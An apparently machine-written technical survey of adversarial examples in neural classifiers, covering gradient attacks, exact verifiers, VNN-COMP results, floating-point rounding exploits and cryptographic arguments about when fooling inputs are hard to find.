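Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that this is a mistake, because the five signs do not cover every case. Defences that do not deliberately interfere with gradients can also have this problem. According to *Auto-ART*, researchers later found misleading gradients in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under some settings.

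### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it this way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen recent defences whose creators had done so. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

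AutoAttack is automatic, so this conclusion applies to it too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and ranks networks by the second figure. A defence called MeanSparse shows why that figure matters. It takes a network that is already adversarially trained and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect, which also makes the gradient zero there. In April 2026 the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, showed these robust accuracies:

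| Dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add about two percentage points of robust accuracy. When the attacker uses BPDA, networks with MeanSparse score slightly below the originals, so the whole apparent gain may have come from gradients that were less useful to the attacker. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which uses only AutoAttack, still ranks the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

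This error is far smaller than many from 2018, and the network kept most of its robustness, which comes from adversarial training, under the stronger attack. But a two-point error is enough to change which network ranks first.

### Networks with planted fooling inputs

When an attack fails on an ordinary network, the failure doesn't show whether a fooling input exists. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain fooling inputs at known points. They planted ten fooling inputs in each of 26 small networks. The networks covered nine designs, with 10, 25 or 75 input values and ε of 0.2 or 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm.

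For each one, they picked a random point near a corner of the allowed region and a wrong label for it. Training then had two goals:

- At the planted point, the wrong label should win, but training stopped pushing once its lead reached 0.01. A larger lead made the point easier to find.
- Everywhere else in the region, the right label should win. Zhou and colleagues attacked the network throughout training, with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and trained it on the points they found.

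Correcting the network at one point could undo earlier corrections, so each round of training also reused the points found in the previous 299 rounds. When Zhou and colleagues trained without reusing earlier points, none of the planted inputs stayed hidden.

Researchers planted 260 fooling inputs, then searched for fooling inputs with AutoAttack and with PGD at 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million gradients per instance. Both attacks found nothing in the regions around 206 of the planted inputs. They also found nothing around 260 other inputs where no fooling input had been planted, so a failed search looked the same whether or not one had been planted.

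The hidden inputs lie very close to the boundary between labels. In one network with 25 input dimensions and ε = 0.5, their average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.00026. A cube that extends this far in each direction fills about $10^{-82}$ of the allowed region, so random starting points would almost never land in it.

SoundnessBench proves that even a very thorough gradient search can miss inputs that fool a network with only 25 input dimensions. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because Zhou and colleagues trained the networks against PGD and kept only the cases where the attacks failed.

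Their main aim was to test exact solvers, which should never declare a region safe if it contains a fooling input. Three well-known solvers made this error. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a bug in how they handled layers that average neighbouring values, and their developers have since fixed it. With 100 seconds per instance, most of the solvers' searches also failed to find the planted inputs.

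Better search methods have since found many inputs of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solver α,β-CROWN found fooling inputs in all 50 SoundnessBench instances, NeuralSAT in 30 and CORA in none. The 2026 edition used 60 new instances, and several solvers proved 14 of them safe. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the seven solvers found fooling inputs in 45, 39, 14, 13, 7, 0 and 0 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose developers also proposed the benchmark, again found the most.

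### Checks before reading a failure as robustness

A failed attack is better evidence of robustness if it passes the following checks, roughly from cheapest to most demanding:

1. Run the same attack code on an ordinary network with the same ε. If it does not fool nearly every image, the code or its settings are at fault.
2. Look at the gradients. If many are zero, or if small steps along the gradient do not raise the loss, the search has no useful direction. Try a loss based on score differences, and start from random points.
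3. Increase the number of steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising.
4. Raise ε to 1/2 in the ℓ∞ norm, for pixels between 0 and 1. Every image can then become the same uniform grey, which gets only one label. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy should fall to 10% or less, and a higher figure means that the attack is missing fooling inputs.
5. Run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square, and try fooling inputs made for other networks. If these succeed on images where the gradient attack fails, the gradients are misleading.
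6. Combine the results image by image, and count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.
7. Design an attack for this particular defence. Replace any flat or non-differentiable part when computing gradients, average over any randomness, and target every component that could reject or alter the input.
8. Test the search where the answer is known, either by planting fooling inputs in a similar network or by comparing its results with those of an exact solver on a network small enough for one.

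## Proving that no fooling input exists

When a gradient attack fails, an exact solver can, given enough time, either find a fooling input or prove that the allowed region contains none. Proving that none exists is usually much harder. A fooling input can be confirmed by running the network once, but deciding robustness is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known type of short proof works for every robust network. In practice, solvers prove robustness by checking many cases, and the number of cases can be exponentially large.

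### Bounding the output

An exact solver first works out the range of each unit's weighted sum z. The four-pixel network from earlier has the score |t| − 0.3. Suppose the starting image is now grey, with every pixel at 0.5. With ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, t stays between −0.2 and 0.2, so the score never exceeds −0.1 and the label is always "flat". To prove this, the solver has to bound the network's two units, max(0, t) and max(0, −t).

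The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Each unit outputs between 0 and 0.2, so their sum is at most 0.4 and the score is at most 0.1. This bound doesn't rule out a fooling input, because a score of 0.1 would mean "edge". The bound is loose because it treats the units as independent, although they can't both be on at once.

A better method bounds each unit's output from above with a straight line. For t between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, t) is at most (t + 0.2)/2, and max(0, −t) is at most (0.2 − t)/2. Adding the two lines cancels t and leaves 0.2, so the score is at most −0.1, which completes the proof.

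For a unit whose z ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above 0, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Such a unit is called undecided because it is on for some inputs in the region and may be off for others. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is linear across the region and needs no approximation.

### Splitting on undecided units

If the bounds are too loose, the solver splits the problem into cases. This is called branch and bound:

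1. Run a gradient attack, and stop if it finds a fooling input.
2. Compute an upper bound on the error score (the highest wrong label's score minus the original label's). If it is below 0, close this branch.
3. Otherwise, pick an undecided unit and create two branches, one in which it is on and one in which it is off. Each choice adds a linear condition on the input, which tightens the bounds.
4. Repeat from step 2 in each open branch. Stop when some branch yields a fooling input or all branches are closed.

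Once a branch has no undecided units left, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer. If $k$ units are undecided at the start, there are at most $2^k$ such branches.

The network for the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses shows how a solver can check far fewer cases than there are on-off patterns. It has 32 units, all undecided when the allowed region is the whole cube, which gives about four billion patterns. Its label switches at an output of 5/2, and its true maximum is 7/3. Straight-line bounds give 8/3 at first, which is too high to rule out a switch. Suppose the solver splits on a unit for x₁. That unit is on when x₁ is above 1/2, so the split also decides the x₁ units in the other seven clauses. The bound is still 8/3 in both branches. After another split on x₂, it drops to 7/3 in all four branches, which completes the proof.

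Other factors also shorten the search in practice. If ε is small, most units are decided from the start. NeuralSAT uses a technique from 3SAT solvers, recording combinations of choices that led to a contradiction so that it doesn't try them again. Other solvers process many branches at once on a graphics card. For networks with few inputs, dividing the allowed region often works better than splitting on units.

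Solvers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex paper. The original solver took between seconds and days per question, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that three solvers answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

### Handing the cases to a general optimiser

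The solver MIPVerify writes the whole question as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided unit with weighted sum z and output y, it adds a variable a that is 0 or 1, and four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force y = z, so the unit is on. If a is 0, they force y = 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the highest y they would allow is u(z − l)/(u − l), the same straight line as before. A general-purpose optimiser then branches on the variables a.

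*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes how MIPVerify uses this encoding. MIPVerify runs a commercial optimiser, Gurobi, to find the smallest lead of the original label anywhere in the region. If that lead is above 0, the network is robust there. Otherwise, the point Gurobi returns is a fooling input. MIPVerify can also look for the nearest fooling input, which makes it possible to measure how much farther away the inputs found by heuristic attacks are.

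### Seven heuristics against an exact solver

Marro and Lombardi made this comparison on about 2,300 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they used three network designs and trained each in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with changes that make exact solving easier. The networks had roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, since larger ones would have taken MIPVerify too long. The networks with ordinary training labelled only 48% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

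They ran seven heuristics on each image, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. Six were attacks, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and a single gradient step, and the seventh added random noise. They kept the closest fooling input that any of the seven found and compared its distance from the image with the distance MIPVerify found.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images left after removing solver crashes | 2,241 | 2,269 |
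| Examples without an optimal bound (excluded below) | 11.95% | 16.30% |
| Average excess distance, thorough attack settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average excess distance, faster attack settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Excess below 1/255, thorough settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |

The full process, including the thorough attacks, MIPVerify and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on one processor core. The faster attack settings took about eight hours on one desktop machine with a graphics card, with similar accuracy. Attacks that use little computation can therefore come close to the exact solver's answers, though these figures don't separate the solver's running time from the rest.

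An excess of 4% rarely changes the result at a fixed ε. If ε is 8/255, an attack with exactly this excess misses a fooling input within that distance only when the nearest one is between about 7.7/255 and 8/255 away. A straight line fitted to the heuristic distances predicted the exact ones almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. A defender could use such a line to correct the estimates, though this would not prove any particular image safe.

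The averages leave out the examples for which MIPVerify did not find an optimal bound. These were hard for the solver and may also have been hard for the attacks. If the attacks overshot by 20% on the excluded MNIST examples, and the distances there were otherwise similar, the overall average would rise from about 4% to 6%. Nobody knows the true distances for those examples, so the gap could be larger. Marro and Lombardi released the fooling inputs as a dataset called UG100, which others can use to compare new attacks with the exact answers.

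### Finding and proving at VNN-COMP

The yearly competition VNN-COMP tests solvers on rented machines of equal cost. Solvers earn 10 points for a correct answer, lose 150 for a wrong one, and get none for a timeout. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among seven solvers, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

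In 2026, thirteen solvers took part, and the main track had 3,373 instances. Many concern images, and others concern aircraft controllers, database indexes or power grids. A counterexample is an input that violates the stated property, so for an image classifier it is a fooling input.

| Solver (2026, main track) | Counterexamples found | Proofs that none exists | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
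| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. Vibecheck, in second place, was new. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs PGD, then tries straight-line bounds, and never splits into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On 200 instances with CIFAR-100 images, both programs found 33 fooling inputs. SuperSimple proved none of the other instances robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 robust and left 40 unresolved. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the results suggest that most of the counterexamples in the competition are easy to find, and that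 the more complex methods in exact solvers are needed mainly for proofs.

One benchmark consists of networks with up to 700 hidden units, built from random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four solvers answered all 100 instances correctly under time limits averaging about 100 seconds per instance. Two others, NNV and n2v, found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable. Random formulas of this size are also easy for ordinary 3SAT solvers, so these results don't contradict the hardness proofs, which concern how running time grows with instance size.

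The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a claim that none exists. They accept the claim unless another solver produces a valid counterexample, so an answer can be accepted without a proof. For example, SobolBox samples inputs to estimate the range of a network's outputs, and reports the network as safe if no violation lies in that range. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet 204 of them counted as proofs. On a benchmark of 200 instances with small vision transformers, the solver ACT reported that it had proved every one, while the next best solver proved 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's creators had removed most of the instances with counterexamples, so wrong claims would have been hard to expose. The organisers hope eventually to require solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can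 check.

### Networks trained to have easy proofs

Even the best solvers rarely succeed on a network trained only to resist attacks. Certified training therefore includes the interval bounds in the training loss. The network then learns weights for which loose bounds are often good enough, so the solver needs fewer splits.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared the two kinds of training. They trained a network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first while keeping the interval bounds tight. They used α,β-CROWN for the proofs.

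| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
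| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

For almost every image given to the certified networks, either an attack finds a fooling input or a proof shows that none exists. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the share of images on which AutoAttack fails is less than one percentage point higher than the share with a proof. But the certified network's accuracy on unaltered images is 20 percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network's.

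The "about 0%" entries rest on little evidence. For each network, the solver failed on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds per image, and Melis and colleagues tested no more. Ten failures in a row would still be fairly likely if the solver could handle one image in ten.

Some proofs remain hard even after certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, a VNN-COMP organiser, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such networks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it timed out on 14%.

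### Robust networks with a known proof

When every solver times out on a network, nobody knows whether the network is robust. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided this problem by building networks that people can prove robust by hand. Their benchmark, VeriStress-GT, appeared in May 2026.

One construction uses pairs of units that receive the same signal s with different constants, such as max(0, s + 0.2) and max(0, s). The first is never smaller than the second, so their difference is never negative. If a network gives the correct label a positive constant plus the average of many such differences, and gives every other label 0, it is robust everywhere. A solver that bounds the two units separately can't tell that the difference is never negative. If s lies between −1 and 1, the first output could be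 as low as 0 and the second as high as 1, so the solver's lower bound for the difference is −1, while the true minimum is 0.

Another construction pairs units whose weighted sums are s + b and −s + c, where b + c is positive. The two sums always add up to b + c, so at least one unit in each pair is on. A solver that treats the units separately has to allow for both being off.

Troxell and colleagues ran five solvers on 225 instances from nine constructions, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table shows how many each solver proved robust.

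| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that shrink every change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Same signal, different constants | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| ε close to the exact safe distance | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| At least one unit on in each pair | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | unsupported |
| All nine constructions | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

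The totals count an instance as unsolved if the solver doesn't support that type of network, which particularly lowers the figures for the last three solvers. All runs used ordinary processors, although α,β-CROWN normally relies on a graphics card. Still, each of these instances has a short proof, which the solvers often failed to find. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the solvers' methods, and a solver that recognised these patterns could avoid it.

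Troxell and colleagues also looked at what distinguishes the instances that time out. The share of undecided units mattered little when the correct label's lead depended on only a few input values, so counting undecided units is not enough to predict how long a proof will take.

Some solvers gave wrong answers. When ε was 99.9% of the exact safe distance, several reported fooling inputs that did not exist, because they treated very small numerical differences as zero. In a separate test on networks that did have fooling inputs, one popular solver declared some of the networks robust because of a bug involving conditions joined by "or", such as "label 2 wins or label 3 wins". The developers have since fixed the bug.

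### When the hardware rounds

A correct proof may not apply to the network that people run. Most solvers assume that the network computes with real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ evaluated from left to right is 0, because the computer can't store $2^{53} + 1$ and rounds it down to $2^{53}$. In the order $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$, the result is 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may use a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

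Jia and Rinard turned such errors into fooling inputs for MIPVerify's proofs, in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just declares it robust. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would change the verdict.
2. Ask MIPVerify for the image in the allowed region on which the original label has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep those that reduce the lead, until rounding errors flip the label.

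The resulting image lies inside the region that MIPVerify certified as safe, but the real program gives it a different label. Jia and Rinard found such images for several implementations of the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Each implementation has its own rounding errors, so an image that fools one may not fool another.

These images lie right at the limit of what the solver could prove, so a safety margin would exclude them. If rounding changes each score by at most e, a proof that the original label leads by more than 2e also holds on the hardware. Finding a reliable e is the difficult part, because it depends on the order of the operations and the sizes of the intermediate numbers.

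An attacker who supplies the network can make the rounding error e very large. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a sum like this can act as a switch that makes a network behave well on one kind of machine and badly on another. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the operations, and every solver they tested failed to detect the bad behaviour. The risk is therefore greatest for someone who relies on a solver to approve networks from strangers.

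Checking the program code itself would take rounding into account, but current tools can rarely do it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. The rounding errors they must detect can be very small. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1) always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

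Rounding also complicates the scoring at VNN-COMP. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the allowed region, so one solver could correctly prove a network robust while another received credit for a fooling input. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the region. If the network's output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the solver still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against another solver's proof.

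## Making fooling inputs hard to find on purpose

Gradient attacks and exact solvers both miss some fooling inputs within their time limits. A defender could try to exploit this by leaving fooling inputs in place and making them too hard to find. Encryption also relies on a search being too slow to finish. Trying all $2^{128}$ possible 128-bit keys would decrypt a message, but at a billion keys per second this would take about $10^{22}$ years.

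### What a defender needs beyond NP-hardness

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time attack fails on some network and input. This doesn't help a defender much, because it doesn't show which networks and inputs those are, and a pair that one attack fails on may be easy for another. A defender needs average-case hardness, meaning a fast way to draw pairs at random such that every polynomial-time attack fails on nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP guarantees this. Hard pairs might exist but be so rare that no fast program could produce them.

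Cryptographers usually make the even stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. ("Negligible" means shrinking faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed c, where n is the input length.) Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, explain that average-case hardness in NP requires a way to generate hard instances, while a one-way function gives a way to generate them together with their solutions. One-way functions therefore imply average-case hardness in NP, which implies P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either converse.

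One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures. A signer has a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, but no polynomial-time attacker can sign a new message, except with negligible probability. Lamport's scheme from 1979 shows the idea for a message of one bit:

1. The signer picks two random numbers, a and b, keeps them secret, and publishes f(a) and f(b) as the verification key.
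2. To sign 0 the signer reveals a, and to sign 1 the signer reveals b.
3. Anyone can apply f to the revealed number and compare the result with the published value.

A forger who has seen the number a would have to invert f to sign the other bit. Longer messages use one pair of numbers per bit, and each key can safely sign only one message.

### A task where fooling inputs exist but fast attackers fail

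Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used signatures to build a learning task of the kind a defender wants. They start with any classifier h for strings of bits that mislabels a small share α of inputs. Changing at most b bits is enough to make it mislabel a much larger share β. Each input in the new task has three parts:

- an original input x;
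- a short signature of x, made with a fresh pair of keys;
- the verification key, stored in an error-correcting code.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover the original message even after someone has changed some of the bits. A simple code repeats each bit five times, and the decoder takes a majority vote, which tolerates two changes per group. Better codes tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the bits, wherever the changes fall.

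The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid for x, the classifier returns h(x), and otherwise it rejects the input. Unaltered inputs always carry valid signatures, so accuracy stays the same. An attacker wins by producing a nearby input that gets a wrong label without being rejected, and has three things to try:

- **Change only the signature.** Even if the new signature is valid, x is the same, so the label is too.
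- **Swap in a different key.** The attacker could generate a new pair of keys and sign anything, but the error-correcting code makes this take more changes than the attacker is allowed.
- **Change x and sign the result.** This requires forging a signature.

Suppose the encoded key has 10,000 bits and tolerates 1,000 changes, the signature has 400 bits, and changing 20 bits of x fools h. An attacker with unlimited computing power can make those 20 changes and then search the $2^{400}$ possible signatures for a valid one, changing at most 420 bits in total. A polynomial-time attacker fails even with 1,000 changes, except on inputs that h already mislabels.

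The proof turns any successful attacker into a forger. The forger gets a verification key and requests a signature on one random x. It then combines x, the signature and the key into an input and runs the attacker on it. If the attacker returns a different x′ that the classifier accepts, the forger has a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. If x is unchanged, the attacker can win only if h mislabels x. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most α plus a negligible amount.

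The classifier contains no secret, so publishing its code does not weaken it. A fooling input is easy to check by running the classifier, so finding one is a problem in FNP. The construction assumes somewhat more than the existence of one-way functions, because its signatures have to be short. If they were long, even an attacker with unlimited computing power might have to change too much of the input to replace one. Garg and colleagues get short signatures by assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

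Rejecting an input isn't always possible. A car, for example, has to act on a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task with two labels and no rejection. Each input carries n copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The classifier returns 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil all n copies to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but a fast attacker can't forge it. An attacker with unlimited computing power can, and so fools the classifier on half of all inputs, which makes it no better than random guessing. Unlike the first task, this one can't be built around an existing classifier, because the label depends only on whether a signature is valid.

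### From a gap back to hard problems

In both tasks, unlimited attackers succeed much more often than fast ones. Garg and colleagues prove that any such gap implies average-case hardness in NP. They assume that fast programs can train the classifier, draw test inputs and compare distances, and that the gap between the two success rates is at least 1 divided by some polynomial. The proof builds a generator of hard formulas:

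1. Train the classifier, draw a test input, and translate the question of whether a fooling input exists into a formula. The formula is satisfiable with probability at least β, but a fast algorithm finds a satisfying assignment with probability at most α.
2. Bundle many of these formulas and ask for solutions to a share halfway between α and β. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a bundle of 1,000 formulas requires 300 solutions. About 500 of the formulas have one, so the bundle is almost always solvable.
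3. Combine many bundles and ask for solutions to all of them. This makes any fast algorithm's chance of success negligible.

Proving such a gap without any assumption would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, so for now every defence of this kind must rest on an unproved assumption. The generator produces hard formulas without their solutions, so it does not give a one-way function. Whether a gap also implies that one-way functions exist is an open question.

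### What photographs lack

Garg and colleagues also leave open whether image classification can have such a gap. A photograph has no part that must match the rest exactly and that only one party can compute. An image classifier's score usually changes gradually with the pixels, so an attacker can see whether a small change helped. A signature check doesn't provide this feedback, since a signature with one wrong bit is usually as invalid as a random string. Signature bits also depend on the rest of the input, so the polynomial-time attack on inputs with independent values doesn't apply.

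For small image networks, any gap seems to be narrow, since heuristic attacks came close to the exact distances in the comparison with MIPVerify.

A camera could sign its photographs, and the classifier could reject any photograph that no longer matched its signature. But the classifier would then also reject photographs that someone had only compressed or cropped. It would still accept a photograph of a stop sign with a misleading sticker on it, because the attacker changed the scene before the camera signed the image.

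Cryptography can also help the wrong side, since a dishonest trainer could plant fooling inputs that are hard for anyone else to find.

### Hard to learn is different from hard to attack

Several papers with similar titles prove that it can be hard to learn a robust classifier. This hurts the defender, who benefits instead when fooling inputs are hard to find.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The paper gives evidence against the data explanation. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited computing power can find one that is nearly as good from a number of examples proportional to log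 N, so even $2^{1000}$ candidates require only a constant multiple of 1,000 examples.

They also showed that classifiers may be easy to fool because finding a robust one takes too much computation. In their task, a simple linear classifier separates the unaltered inputs, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. But finding the robust classifier takes exponentially many steps for any statistical query algorithm, which is one that uses only approximate averages over the data. Most common training methods, such as stochastic gradient descent, are of this kind. The result needs no unproved assumption, but it does not rule out a faster algorithm of another kind.

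Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used cryptography to extend the result to all polynomial-time algorithms. In its classification task, one class contains random strings and the other contains the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random to any fast test. The generator uses a number N, the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can recognise its output. Each input also contains an extra value that reveals the label, so ordinary training succeeds by reading that value. Once an attacker overwrites it, the classifier has to recognise the generator's output without the primes. This is impossible in polynomial time under the quadratic residuosity assumption that no fast algorithm can reliably tell squares from certain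 non-squares in arithmetic modulo N.

Degwekar and colleagues found that, even with the primes, the fast robust classifier in this example handles only a constant number of changed bits, because it tries to undo every possible set of changes. They fixed this with an error-correcting code and replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that one-way functions exist. Their task uses a pseudorandom function, which computes one bit $F_k(x)$ from a string x and a secret key k, and looks like a random function to anyone without k. One class contains encodings of x followed by $F_k(x)$, and the other contains encodings of x followed by the opposite bit. An extra bit at the front again reveals the label.

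A classifier given k can decode the string, compute $F_k(x)$ and compare. It gives the right label even if an attacker changes an eighth of the bits. A learner given only examples can't predict $F_k$ on a new x, so its classifier does no better than chance after the attacker overwrites the front bit.

In these tasks the attack is trivial, since the attacker only has to overwrite one value. In the signature tasks, the defender has a good classifier from the start and the attacker faces the hard problem. Both kinds of hardness can occur in the same task. Garg and colleagues add signatures to a task that is hard to learn robustly. Any classifier that a fast learner produces for the combined task can be fooled by altering nearly any input, but a classifier exists that fast attackers can't fool.

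Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If a fast robust classifier exists for some task but no fast algorithm can learn one, then one-way functions exist. If the task has some further natural properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. They would find it very surprising if sorting images produced cryptography, so they suggest that robust image classifiers may be learnable and that researchers have yet to find the right algorithm. This argument is only suggestive, partly because they count a task as hard to learn only if a single fast attacker defeats every classifier a fast learner could produce.

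### Choosing robust weights

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi study the defender's problem without any assumption about data. The defender is given a ReLU network with adjustable parameters, one input, a distance ε and a fast test of which parameter settings are permitted, and must decide whether some permitted setting makes the network robust within ε of that input. They prove that this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which places it one level above the attacker's problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

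The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether, in a formula with two groups of variables, θ and y, some choice of θ makes the formula false for every y. For the formula "θ and y", setting θ to false does this. The network computes the formula, with θ as its parameters and y encoded in its input, so a robust setting of the parameters is a choice of θ that makes the formula false for every y.

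Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. But the hardness depends on which parameter settings are permitted, and the proof permits only 0 or 1 for each parameter. If every setting were allowed, a defender could set all the weights of an ordinary network to 0, and no input could fool it because every input would get the same label. Real training is restricted differently, because it has to keep the network accurate. The theorem is also about the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that robust training may take reasonable effort in particular circumstances.

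### Attacking every input before answering

A defender can reverse the asymmetry by doing more work each time the classifier runs. In Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack method, the defender runs an exact attack on every incoming input. If the attack finds a fooling input within ε, the classifier rejects the incoming input or passes it to a person. Otherwise it returns the usual label.

If a classifier runs an exact attack on each input and rejects the input when the attack succeeds, it stops every attack within ε, because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε away, and the label changes. The original x is then within ε of x′ and has a different label, so the exact attack on x′ succeeds and the classifier rejects x′.

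An attacker who can change the input by more than ε has to find an x′ that has a wrong label and is robust within ε. Checking x′ takes more than one run of the network because the check must cover the whole region around it. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such a point exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard. Any classifier that runs in polynomial time has an attack problem in NP, so raising the attacker's problem to $\Sigma_2^P$ requires a slower classifier.

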